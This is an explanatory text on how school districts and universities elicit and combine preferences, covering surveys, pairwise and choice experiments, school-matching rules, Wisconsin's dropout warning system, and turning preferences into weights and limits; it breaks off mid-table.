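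What parents encourage at home may reveal little about the rules they would choose for schools. EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND asked 1,000 parents of teenagers in May 2026 what they told their children about using AI for schoolwork. Fifty-six per cent encouraged it to some degree, 24% discouraged all use, and 20% had not discussed it. Education Week's *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* (2026) reports that even among parents who thought AI undermines critical thinking, 53% encouraged their children to use it. A parent may want the school to block AI for everyone but, until it does, encourage her child to use it so that he is not the only one in the class without it.

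The surveys indicate that many parents want limits on pupils' use of AI. It is unclear how many want a total ban, since the figure is 56% in one survey and at most 19% in the other. The surveys also don't show how much parents care. In the foundation's survey, only 4% named AI as their biggest concern for the school year, while 38% named school safety. A district considering an AI maths tutor should specify the tool, the pupils' ages, the task and the alternative in its own survey question. It can measure the effect of wording by randomly splitting the parents in half and giving each half a different version.

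### Pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, people pick one of two options. They have to give something up, and they don't have to decide what a 4 on a rating scale means. Hüllermeier and Słowiński recommend such judgments over asking for weights directly. To state a weight, a parent would have to say how many extra minutes on the bus a later school start is worth, and her answer would have to hold for both short and long rides. Psychologists have found that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them.

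Comparing every pair takes six questions for four timetables, 45 for ten and 190 for 20, so each parent usually answers only some of them. A single answer shows which option she prefers but not by how much. The designer can also ask how strong her preferences are, such as whether she prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, but this is harder to answer.

Analysts often estimate scores from the percentage of people who choose each option. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, s, and assumes that

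probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y))

If two options have equal scores, each is chosen 50% of the time. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap between two scores as the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose the first option. Suppose a district tests three draft timetables, X, Y and Z.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Odds | Score gap |
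|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y, observed | 75% | 3 to 1 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Y against Z, observed | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| X against Z, predicted | 82% | 4.5 to 1 | ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50 |

The model adds the first two gaps to get the third, which is the same as multiplying the odds. It then predicts odds of 4.5 to 1, meaning that about 82% of parents will choose X over Z. If such predictions are accurate, the district can score many timetables without asking about every pair.

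Suppose the district asks about X and Z after all, and only 55% choose X. The observed gap is 0.20, far below the predicted 1.50. A discrepancy this large would arise by chance about one time in nine with 20 parents answering each question, but less than one time in a thousand with 100 different parents for each question. In the second case, the district should conclude that the model is wrong.

The model assumes that every timetable has one score, which stays the same whatever the alternative and applies to all parents. Either part can fail. Parents may compare X with Y by start time but X with Z by the length of the bus ride, so that a different feature decides each comparison. Or there may be groups of parents who want different things. These 100 parents would produce exactly the observed percentages:

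| Ranking, best first | Parents |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 35 |
| X, Z, Y | 20 |
| Z, X, Y | 20 |
| Y, Z, X | 25 |

Each of them has a firm and consistent ranking. The model treats the 25 choices of Y over X as a typical parent's occasional wavering, but the parents who made them may all live on the same long bus route. The district could look for such a group by having each parent compare all three timetables, or by fitting separate scores for different neighbourhoods.

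Even when the predictions hold, a score gap may not reflect how much anyone cares. If 75% of people prefer X, the gap is still 1.10 even if they prefer it only slightly and Y would spare the other 25% an hour's travel a day. A designer who enters the gap into an objective as a utility is treating the number of people who prefer X as a measure of how strongly they prefer it.

### Choice experiments

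In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several features at once. Researchers first list the features and give each a few levels. For an anti-bullying programme, *What Influences Educators' Design Preferences for Bullying Prevention Programs?* suggests features such as the quality of the evidence, the training time and the number of supervisors in playgrounds and hallways. Like other choice experiments, the study assumes that a package's value to a person is the sum of the values of its features plus a random error. Researchers vary the features independently and work out from the choices how much each level contributes to that value.

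Mai, Köchling and Wehner (2022) used the method in *This Student Needs to Stay Back* to find out how far teachers rely on a learning platform's predictions. In 2020, 372 instructors in Germany each made 16 choices between two invented pupils aged about 12, picking the one they judged the better performer. Each pupil's profile showed a name, a picture, a curve of activity on the platform, the number of online exams passed, the level of parental support and an automatic recommendation. The recommendation read either "promotion is recommended" or "promotion is endangered", with no explanation of how the platform had reached it.

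| Feature | Share of total influence | Average utility of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exams passed, out of 18 | 32.6% | 3: −75.7; 9: 0.4; 17: 75.3 |
| Platform's recommendation | 26.3% | Endangered: −57.6; recommended: 57.6 |
| Activity on the platform | 20.7% | Never: −42.7; before exams: −1.0; constant: 43.8 |
| Parental support | 12.5% | Little: 19.0; moderate: 2.9; high: −21.9 |
| Name and picture | 7.9% | From −5.3 to 5.9 |

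The utilities can be added up to compare pupils. A girl who passed nine exams and has the platform's recommendation scores 0.4 + 57.6 = 58.0. A girl who is otherwise alike but passed 17 exams, and whose promotion is labelled endangered on the platform, scores 75.3 − 57.6 = 17.7. On these averages, an unexplained label outweighs eight more passed exams. A rating scale could have missed this, since instructors might well have rated both exams and recommendations as "important".

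The shares of influence depend on the levels that the researchers chose. Exams came first partly because the number passed ranged from 3 to 17. If every pupil had passed either 9 or 17, the difference between the two levels would have been about 75 points, compared with 115 for the recommendation. The recommendation would then probably have come first. Exams therefore matter more than the recommendation only for the ranges in this experiment, and a designer should not copy the percentages into an objective as weights.

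The method also takes more effort than a rating scale. Each of the 16 choices involved two pupils, each described by five features, so respondents had ten pieces of information to consider. Tired respondents may simplify the task by looking at only one or two features, and the analyst can't easily tell this from a real preference. The levels combine into 216 different pupils, so no one could have answered every possible question. The analyst predicts the missing answers by adding up utilities, and these predictions will be wrong if features interact, for instance if a warning counts for more when a pupil has passed few exams.

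The first experiment may have exaggerated the label's influence, because instructors had little other information. In a follow-up with 95 teachers, Mai and colleagues described four pupils by their usual grades and the teacher's notes, asked for a final grade, then added the platform's data and asked again. Average grades moved by less than one step on a 16-step scale. The grade of the pupil with a warning dropped by about a third of a step, and the warning's effect was statistically significant. Teachers who know their pupils may therefore rely on a platform much less than the first experiment suggests, although the follow-up also used invented pupils.

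Mai and colleagues measured how instructors use a recommendation, not whether they want one. A university choosing a marking system would learn more from a design like the one in *AI-assisted marking in higher education*. In this University of Melbourne experiment, 340 students chose repeatedly between ways of marking their work. The options varied in who did the marking (a human, an AI or both), whether the marking recognised creativity, the evidence of reliability, how feedback was combined, and how long it took. Who did the marking influenced choices most, and students consistently preferred humans and AI together. Unlike students who only agreed that a human should review the marks, these students saw the turnaround time for each option when they chose.

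Choice experiments present hypothetical choices and assume that the preferences people show in them drive what they do in real life, as *Preferences of health professions learners* points out in its review of their use in medical and health training. A student who accepts a week's delay in an experiment may feel differently when she is waiting for her own mark. People may also choose answers that make them look good. Lavik, Ness and colleagues included a choice experiment in a survey of 426 students at the University of Bergen and concluded that students take a principled stance on AI in academic work. But students have a reason to sound principled when their own university asks about something close to cheating, and a choice experiment may weaken that reason but doesn't remove it.

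### Adaptive questions and interviews by a language model

On a fixed form, the respondent's earlier answers make many later questions redundant. In adaptive questioning, a program uses each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a designer wants to know how many extra minutes on the bus a parent would accept for her child to start school at 8:40 instead of 7:50, and her limit is between 0 and 64. The first question is whether she would accept 32 minutes. If she would, the next question uses 48, and if not, 16. Each answer halves the remaining range, so six answers narrow her limit to within a minute. Six fixed questions at even intervals would narrow it only to within about nine.

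The USC Center for AI in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* describes a comparison method for decisions with many features. An algorithm picks pairwise comparisons from a large bank, and respondents say whether they prefer A, prefer B or are indifferent. The centre developed the method for policymakers who allocate scarce housing in Los Angeles and can answer only a limited number of questions. A school board deciding how to weigh travel time against mixed intakes would be in a similar position.

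Early mistakes distort the results more in an adaptive survey. If a parent would accept only ten minutes but misreads the first question and says yes, she will never see a question below 32 minutes, and the program will record a falsely precise limit of just over 32. Repeating one early question near the end would catch some of these errors. The survey's efficiency also depends on the model used to select the questions. If that model leaves out any interaction between travel time and start time, the survey won't include the question that would reveal one.

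A language model can generate a new question instead of choosing one from a bank. If a parent types "not too early", the follow-up can be whether she would still want 8:40 if the bus ride took 20 minutes longer, and then why. This combines some of the openness of an interview with the low cost of a form. But parents then answer different questions, which makes their answers harder to count, and a leading follow-up can prompt a parent to state a preference she doesn't hold.

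Two studies described earlier give indirect evidence on whether such interviews work better than fixed forms. In Drossman and colleagues' tests, conversation worked better than a single message, but the stakeholders were simulated and the comparison did not include a well-made questionnaire. Ellis and Huang's real participants found it hard to write good instructions, and a good interviewer might help with that. Neither result shows that a chatbot would serve a parent better than 16 carefully designed choices.

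A district could test this itself by randomly assigning parents to either a fixed form or an interview of the same length. A week later, all the parents would choose between several pairs of real draft timetables, and the district would check which method had predicted those choices better. It would also need to ask some parents the same questions twice, because people whose answers change are hard to predict with any method.

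Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe a tradition of decision aiding in which people form their preferences while answering questions, rather than having them beforehand. If that is right, an interview can predict a parent's later choices well because it helped to form the parent's preferences. To check for this, the district could include a third group of parents who make the same choices without being interviewed first. If the interviewed parents choose differently from that group, the interview has changed what they want.

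## Using ranked lists to assign schools and courses

Many districts fill school places by asking each family for a ranked list of schools. A matching rule then assigns pupils from the lists, so nobody has to estimate weights. Unlike the answers in a survey or choice experiment, the list has consequences, because the child may get any school on it. This gives parents a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to misstate their preferences if that could get their child a better school. Economists designed the matching rules in common use to remove the incentive to misstate preferences.

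### Deferred acceptance with three pupils

New York City has used a rule called deferred acceptance to assign pupils to high schools since 2003. The rule needs families' ranked lists of schools and each school's priority order for pupils, which may depend on where they live, their earlier grades or a random number. In this invented example, three schools have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
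|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | Oak | Elm | Pine |
| Ben's list | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| Cal's list | Elm | Oak | Pine |
| Oak's priorities | Ben | Ana | Cal |
| Elm's priorities | Ana | Cal | Ben |
| Pine's priorities | Ana | Ben | Cal |

1. Ana applies to Oak, and Ben and Cal apply to Elm. Elm provisionally keeps Cal, who has priority, and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Oak, which keeps him and rejects Ana.
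3. Ana applies to Elm, which keeps her and rejects Cal.
4. Cal applies to Oak, which keeps Ben and rejects Cal.
5. Cal applies to Pine, which has a free place. Everyone now has a school, so the provisional places become final.

Ana gets Elm, Ben gets Oak and Cal gets Pine. The result is stable, meaning that no pupil loses a place at a school they would prefer to someone with lower priority there. Ana and Ben would both like to swap, but deferred acceptance doesn't allow this because Ben would then have a place at Elm, where Cal has priority over him. Another common rule, top trading cycles, lets pupils trade their priorities, so Ana would get Oak and Ben would get Elm. Cal would get Pine either way. The district has to decide whether Cal's priority at Elm should block the swap, because this can't be determined from the families' lists.

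### What strategy-proof means

A matching rule is strategy-proof if no family can get a school it prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever other families submit. Deferred acceptance has this property because acceptances stay provisional until the end. Ben lost nothing by trying Elm first, since Oak still took him in step 2, even though Ana had applied earlier. If acceptances were final immediately, Ana would get Oak and Cal would get Elm in step 1, leaving Ben with Pine. Ben could then have done better by falsely ranking Oak first.

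Parents don't always know or believe this. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021), a San Francisco parent says that some people advised listing as many schools as possible, while others advised listing only two to improve the chances of getting them. The second piece of advice is harmful under a strategy-proof rule. If Ana listed only Oak, she would end up without a place, and Cal would get Elm.

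The guarantee also weakens when a district limits the length of the list. With a limit of two schools, Cal's true list would be Elm and Oak, and neither would take him. He would do better to replace Oak with Pine. New York allows 12 choices. *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 250,000 applicants there and found that 28% used all 12. The others had room for more schools, so they had no reason to misstate their order of preference, although some may have left out schools they thought they couldn't get.

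Even without a limit, people make mistakes. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* examines a match that adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014 and where applicants could rank the same study programme with and without funding. Some mistakes are visible in this setting, because an applicant who ranks the unfunded place above the funded one is almost certainly misreporting her preference. Few people would rather pay for the same course.

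A strategy-proof assignment method protects only families that already have a ranking. It doesn't help parents find out which schools they would prefer, which was a large part of the work in San Francisco.

### Why San Francisco voted to replace its system

San Francisco's school district introduced a variant of top trading cycles in 2011. Families could rank as many of the city's schools as they liked. Elementary schools gave priority first to siblings of current pupils and then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district's first aim was to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved pupils in the same schools. In December 2018, its board voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased and many parents were unhappy.

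Robertson and colleagues used value-sensitive design to study what had gone wrong. This method identifies the values people want a technology to serve and then checks whether it serves them in practice. The researchers read the district's policies, interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 Reddit posts and examined the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. They concluded that the system relied on incorrect assumptions about families.

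San Francisco had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent said it was "like a full time job doing all the school tours." The designers had assumed that families would already know how they would rank them. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", and many thought it was mostly random, although chance only broke ties between pupils with equal priority.

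Families with priority for underserved areas listed 5.5 schools on average, and other families listed 11.6. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may show strategic behaviour by better-off families, but this seems doubtful. When lists can be any length, a long truthful list protects a family from a bad assignment, so a designer would recommend one. Families with priority also had less need for a long list because, as the researchers acknowledge, 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other applicants.

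Children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57% at other children's schools. A district that looked only at first choices would miss this gap and consider the 96% a success. The priority probably did help these children, since the figure for the average school in their own neighbourhoods was about 32%. But it could not make a distant school easier to get to. One parent without a car rejected a suggested school because she couldn't take a kindergartner with special needs three blocks uphill in the rain.

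The lists also limited how far the system could integrate schools. Families of different races and incomes tended to list different schools, and a rule that satisfies preferences reproduces that pattern. The district had expected choice to lead to integration, but the rule did not require it.

The study gives plausible reasons for the failure, but it can't show how much of the rise in segregation the system caused, because it doesn't estimate what would have happened under another rule. The interviews also missed many of the families the district most wanted to help. Twelve of the 13 parents gave details of their households, and all 12 households included someone with a bachelor's degree.

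### Who can say what in a ranked list

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that ranking a fixed set of options gives families an unequal voice. A family with a car and a good school nearby can express most of what it wants in a ranked list, but a family that wants a better school in its own neighbourhood can't rank one that doesn't exist. For example, San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council asked the district to create good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods and protect local pupils' access to them, which parents couldn't request by ranking existing schools.

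Robertson and Salehi propose letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes, or comment on the order of priorities. They also want families to discuss the system's aims together. In 2014, a doctoral student showed the district simulations in which giving local children priority over those from underserved areas would have made access less equitable, and the district rejected the change. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have simulations like these too. However, parents find weights hard to state, and someone has to choose the factors.

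A later study looked at how the form of a preference report affects who can take part. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023), in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, drew on 27 interviews. They combined the 13 from San Francisco with 14 from neighbouring Oakland, where they deliberately recruited families of colour, low-income families and people with limited English. Four of the Oakland participants worked in schools, the district office or a community organisation. Oakland lets families list at most six schools. The study judges a form of report by three properties:

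- **Expressiveness** is the range of needs that people can communicate. A list doesn't give reasons, so a district that sees few poor families applying to a good school may send them leaflets when they need a bus.
- **Cost** is the effort of turning needs into a report. One single mother in Oakland took a week-long class on how to apply and choose a school.
- **Collectivism** is the extent to which individual reports can achieve shared goals. Several parents valued diverse schools, but the form asked only where they wanted their own child to go.

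The properties can conflict. A longer form with space for reasons would be more expressive but take more time, which some families don't have. Collective goals can also conflict with a parent's duty to her own child. An Oakland parent, speaking of under-resourced schools that other parents avoid, asked "why would it be okay for me to have to put my baby there?" The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers found participants through online groups, community organisations and personal contacts.

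### The market designers' reply

Economists who design matching rules can answer that families' difficulties should be compared with those they would face under the alternatives. Before 2003, New York had no coordinated system, and some pupils received several offers while others waited. According to Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues, earlier research found that coordinated assignment reduced the share of pupils whom officials had to place by hand and probably left pupils better off on average. Assigning children to their neighbourhood school would spare parents from researching schools, but it would also reproduce neighbourhood segregation. Many families also want a school outside their neighbourhood. For 2013–14, 54% of San Francisco's kindergarten applicants did not list their local school.

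The economist Parag Pathak, as summarised by Robertson and colleagues, also argues for choice on the grounds that schools few families list have to improve to attract pupils, and that the district can use the lists to see where to intervene. Critics answer that parents often judge schools by reputation and stereotype, so an unpopular school may not be a bad one. If the district closes it, poor pupils of colour often bear the loss. The argument that competition improves schools therefore depends on what parents look for when they choose, which researchers can test.

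Pathak has also acknowledged that early theory overlooked or simplified problems that matter in practice. Some remedies keep the matching approach. In a 2023 study, Robertson and colleagues, whose fields include economics, law and sociology, suggest giving each family fewer schools to choose from. Families then have less research to do, and the district can offer a school to a more balanced group of pupils. San Francisco's planned zones take the same approach. Robertson and colleagues also suggest changing the matching rule itself to take account of collective goals.

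Both sides have a point because they are judging different things. A strategy-proof rule makes it safe to submit a true list, and the San Francisco studies don't refute that. But a district that wants integrated schools has to build that aim into its priorities, menus or limits, because the lists record preferences about something else.

### Course Match and the mistakes students make

Ranking is harder for university students because they need several courses at once, and a student choosing five courses from 25 has 53,130 possible schedules. Course Match, a system for business schools and other universities, therefore asks students to rate individual courses and lets them adjust the score for pairs that go together well or badly. The software gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money. It then looks for course prices at which every student can have the schedule they rate highest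 among those they can afford, and no course is seriously overfilled.

A student's course ratings can contradict her choice between two schedules. Suppose she rates finance at 80, marketing at 60, statistics at 50 and negotiation at 45. A schedule of finance and negotiation scores 125, and one of marketing and statistics scores 110. If she still picks marketing and statistics, one of her answers is wrong. She may have forgotten to record that finance and negotiation both have heavy workloads, or she may have compared the schedules too quickly.

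In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) used direct comparisons like this to test the mechanism behind Course Match with students' real preferences. Students generally preferred the schedules it produced to those from the older system, in which they bid points for courses. But their reports often contradicted their direct choices, and these mistakes made their schedules worse than accurate reports would have.

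Comparisons can also help correct the ratings. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) added a learned model to Course Match. The model chooses comparison questions for each student and uses the answers to revise its estimate of the student's preferences. With ten questions per student, average utility rose by 7% to 11%, and the utility of the worst-off student rose by 17% to 29%. The worst-off student may have gained most because a single serious mistake in the ratings can spoil a whole schedule.

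These figures come from computer simulations based on real data, in which the researchers knew each student's true utility and could measure exactly how much the questions helped. A real student's true utility is unknown, and a student who answers ten extra questions carelessly may add new mistakes. A university could test the method after the match by asking students to choose between their schedules from the two versions, without telling them which is which.

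### What the lists suggest that parents value

Researchers also use submitted lists to infer what parents value in a school. They treat each list as a series of choices: the first school is the family's favourite of all those available, the second is its favourite of the rest, and so on. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues assume that a school's utility to a family is

popularity of the school − c × distance in miles + a random error

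Popularity and the penalty per mile of distance, c, vary between 360 groups of pupils, defined by characteristics such as sex, race, family income and earlier test scores. A computer finds the values that make the submitted lists most likely, much as it would fit Bradley–Terry scores to pairwise comparisons. The average penalty in New York was 0.33 per mile. If two schools are equally popular and one is a mile closer, the model predicts that about 58% of families will prefer the closer one (1 / (1 + e^−0.33) ≈ 0.58).

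The next step is to find out what makes a school popular. According to Harris and Larsen (2019), earlier studies of ranked lists consistently found that parents prefer schools that are close to home and have high test scores. But a school's scores may be high because it enrols pupils who would do well anywhere, which economists call high peer quality, or because it teaches well, which makes it effective. Suppose pupils at Oak average 80 and would have averaged 80 at a typical school, while pupils at Elm average 70 but would have averaged 60. Elm is the more effective school, although Oak has higher scores.

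Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues estimated peer quality and effectiveness for 316 New York high schools, using pupils' backgrounds, earlier scores and later results. They measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much schools typically differ. When they considered each quality separately, one extra unit of peer quality was associated with 0.42 units more popularity, and one extra unit of effectiveness in maths with 0.24. But effective schools also tended to have high-achieving pupils. When the researchers considered both qualities together, the figure for peer quality barely changed and the figure for effectiveness fell to about zero.

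The main finding held for graduation and college attendance as well as test scores, and in every group of families studied. Parents also did not tend to choose schools that were especially effective for children like their own. Adding school safety and teachers' qualifications to the analysis did not change the main finding. The estimates of effectiveness agreed with results from random tie-breaking at some schools, but that check was too weak to rule out modest errors.

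This evidence counts against the hope that school choice will reward good teaching. Parents' lists put pressure on schools that enrol low achievers, whether or not those schools teach well. Schools can respond by selecting pupils more carefully, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that New York schools did so after 2003.

Parents may still care about teaching. During the years of the study, the city's school reports gave test results but no measure of pupils' progress, so parents had little way of telling which schools were effective. They may have used high-achieving pupils as a sign of good teaching. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues caution that the choices fit both this explanation and a wish for high-achieving classmates.

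For this reason, a designer shouldn't copy the inferred weights into an objective. She would give good teaching a weight of about zero, even if parents had been looking for it. The weight on distance also combines parents' dislike of travel with the lack of a car or a bus, and it would be out of date as soon as the district added a bus route.

Peer quality has a further problem as an objective, because a district can't increase it for everyone. Suppose four pupils with expected scores of 90, 80, 60 and 50 fill two schools of two. If the two strongest go to the same school, the schools average 85 and 55. If the pupil with 90 is placed with the one with 50, and 80 with 60, both schools average 70. Averaged across pupils, peer quality is 70 in both cases, and in any other arrangement. An optimiser set to maximise that average would therefore rate every assignment equally. If the district used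 the same measure to decide which schools to expand, it would favour those that already had the strongest pupils.

A family's list is still good evidence of where it wants its own child to go, given what it knows about the schools and which ones it can reach. To learn what parents want schools to be good at, a district would have to ask questions that separate the quality of a school's teaching from the achievement of its pupils. For example, a choice experiment could ask parents to choose between a school with high-achieving pupils and average teaching and one with average pupils and excellent teaching.

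## Turning preferences into measures, weights and limits

A matching rule can use families' ranked lists directly, but an optimiser needs an objective and limits, which a designer has to build from what people said in interviews, surveys and choice experiments. The designer chooses a measure for each concern, puts the measures on comparable scales, and decides which to treat as limits and which can be traded off. She then sets weights and combines the answers of people who disagree.

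### Choosing a measure: dropout warnings in Wisconsin

People who support a dropout warning system usually want more students to graduate. Wisconsin's education department ran such a system, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. Its learned models used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. The department compared each estimate with a threshold of 78.5%, allowing a margin of error of about three points. It labeled students "high risk" if their estimate was below the threshold by more than the margin, "low risk" if it was above by more than the margin, and "moderate risk" otherwise. About 11% of students were labeled high risk each year.

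Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analysed about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade. The system sorted these students well by risk, as nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group.

Accurate sorting doesn't show that anyone stayed in school because of a label. To estimate the labels' effect, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and below a cut-off. Two students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are very similar, but one may be labelled high risk and the other moderate. A jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the label and whatever the school did about it. Among 1,888 students within one point of the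 cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly negative. Labelling students moderate risk instead of low risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

These estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs, who were the least at risk in each labelled group. They also can't show which kinds of help worked. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded what they did. Evidence from elsewhere is also modest. In a federal trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools that received a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of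 AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure, whereas Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes.

Predictive accuracy has another flaw as an objective, because helping students can lower it. Suppose a system flags 100 students, 40 of whom would drop out without help. If counsellors persuade five of the 40 to stay, only 35 of the 100 warnings come true. A designer who ranked systems by the share of correct warnings would prefer one that led to no help.

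A better measure would be how much a student's chance of graduating would rise with help. In a hypothetical example, tutoring would raise one student's chance from 40% to 42% and another's from 75% to 85%. Ranking by risk would put the first student ahead even though the second would benefit more. Some people would still reasonably prefer to help the first student because she is worse off, and the designer could record that preference as a separate measure. To measure benefit, the designer would need data on the effects of tutoring, which are harder to collect than data on who graduated.

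Scores also differed by race among students at equal risk. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students closer to 60, so a school that worked through its list from the lowest score would have reached the White students first.

Students had objections that no measure of accuracy would capture. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin wrote that it felt wrong for their skin colour to affect whether the system labelled them high risk. The department's page, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, explains that demographic attributes helped to compare each student with the most similar earlier students. That explanation concerns accuracy and doesn't address the students' objection. A former Milwaukee student told The Markup, in *Takeaways from Our Investigation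 into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

Wisconsin may not have needed individual scores to decide where to direct help. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and median income. Of the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the model using all the data and 68% for the model using only school and district data. If help adds five percentage points to the graduation chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping the students on either list produces the same number of extra graduates. The school-based list also allows remedies such as smaller classes, and five high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

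This argument holds only if help works equally well for students on both lists, which nobody has tested. The school-based list also misses struggling students in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they caution against applying the result to places less segregated by income or otherwise unlike Wisconsin. In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of school staff and students.

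### Putting measures on comparable scales

Suppose a district compares two timetables on the number of buses and the average change in start time, and both measures count equally. The designer can't add buses to minutes, so she first needs to put them on the same scale. A common method gives the best option on each measure a 0 and the worst a 1, and places any others in between.

| Options compared | Timetable A (100 buses, 20 minutes) | Timetable B (110 buses, 10 minutes) | Better |
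|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Tie |
| A, B and C (150 buses, 15 minutes) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | B |
| A, B and D (105 buses, 60 minutes) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | A |

C is worse than B on both measures, and D is worse than A on both, so neither could win. But adding C stretches the bus scale, which makes B's ten extra buses count for very little. Adding D does the same for A's ten extra minutes of change. A planner could, even unintentionally, decide the result by including a bad draft.

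The district can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone drafts a timetable. For buses, 0 could be the current fleet and 1 the largest fleet the board would pay for. The district could also keep the original units and express the weight as an exchange rate, such as one bus for every two minutes of change.

The designer also has to decide whether every step on a scale matters equally. Ten more minutes on a bus probably matter more to a child who already rides for an hour than to one who rides for five minutes. A scale that ignores this will favour plans that concentrate long rides on a few children.

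### Deciding between limits and weights

Suppose a district has three plans and has scored their bus cost and disruption from 0 to 10, with lower scores better.

| Plan | Bus cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 6 |
| R | 10 | 0 |

Many people would choose Q as a compromise, and it is on the trade-off curve, since no other plan is better on one measure without being worse on the other. But no weighted sum ever selects it. If the weight on bus cost is w and the weight on disruption is 1 − w, the scores are:

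- P: 10 × (1 − w)
- Q: 6w + 6 × (1 − w) = 6
- R: 10 × w

Q always scores 6. R scores 5 or less when w is 0.5 or less, and P scores less than 5 when w is above 0.5, so one of them always has a lower, and therefore better, score than Q.

Limits can select Q. If the district accepts no more than 7 on either measure, P fails on disruption and R fails on bus cost, leaving only Q. Limiting only disruption to 7 would also be enough if the solver then minimizes bus cost, because it will choose Q at 6 over R at 10.

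A designer who tries different weights until the plan looks fair would never find Q, the compromise. The solver returns R, the most expensive plan, when the weight on bus cost is 0.49, and P, the most disruptive plan, when it is 0.51. Families who say that cost and disruption matter equally could get either extreme, and the district might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

Weighted sums do find many compromises. Equal weights would select Q if it scored 4 on both measures. But Q is worse than the average of P and R, which is 5 on both measures, so no weighted sum of these scores will select it. A weighted sum counts each extra point the same, however bad the score already is. If the tenth point of disruption hurts families more than the first, the designer can square the scores before adding them. With equal weights, P and R then total 100 each and Q totals 72, so Q is selected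 without the need for a limit.

Limits have problems too. If the district set a limit of 5 on both measures, no plan would pass. A limit can also reject a plan over a tiny difference. With a limit of 7 on both measures, a plan with a cost of 7.1 and a disruption of 1 would fail, while one with 7 on both would pass, although most people would probably prefer the first.

To find out whether a parent's preference is a limit or a weight, a designer can ask what would change her mind. If she objects to a 7:50 start but would accept it for a bus ride that is 20 minutes shorter, her preference belongs in the objective as a weight. If no realistic offer would persuade her, she is describing a limit, although the district still has to decide whether one family's limit should bind everyone. Some limits are set by law, regardless of anyone's preferences. For the others, the designer should report what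 the district would gain by relaxing each one. If raising a cap on bus rides from 45 to 46 minutes would mean the district needs ten fewer buses, the board may want to reconsider the cap.

### Setting the weights

A weight is easiest to justify when it is based on how much of one thing people said they would give up for another. Suppose parents would typically accept 12 extra minutes on the bus to have school start at 8:40 instead of 7:50. If each minute on the bus counts as 1 in the objective, the later start should count as 12.

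A weight makes sense only for a stated range, as with the shares of influence in the German experiment on promotion recommendations. The designer can therefore ask whether it matters more to cut the fleet from 120 buses to 100 or to cut the average change in start time from 20 minutes to 10, instead of asking how important bus cost is.

Overlapping measures can distort weights too. If an objective includes the number of buses, the fuel bill and the number of drivers, each with a weight of 1, it counts transport costs three times. The designer should combine such measures or divide one weight among them.

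A designer can also let people choose among plans instead of choosing weights. She runs the solver with many different limits, collects plans along the trade-off curve, and shows them to people. This would reveal a plan like Q, but it requires more work from everyone.

### Combining people who disagree

Now suppose the district asks three groups about three other plans and records each group's utility for each plan from 0 to 10. Higher is better this time.

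| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Teachers | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Students | 0 | 6 | 10 |

An aggregation rule turns these numbers into one decision. Different rules select different plans, and so do different ways of counting.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
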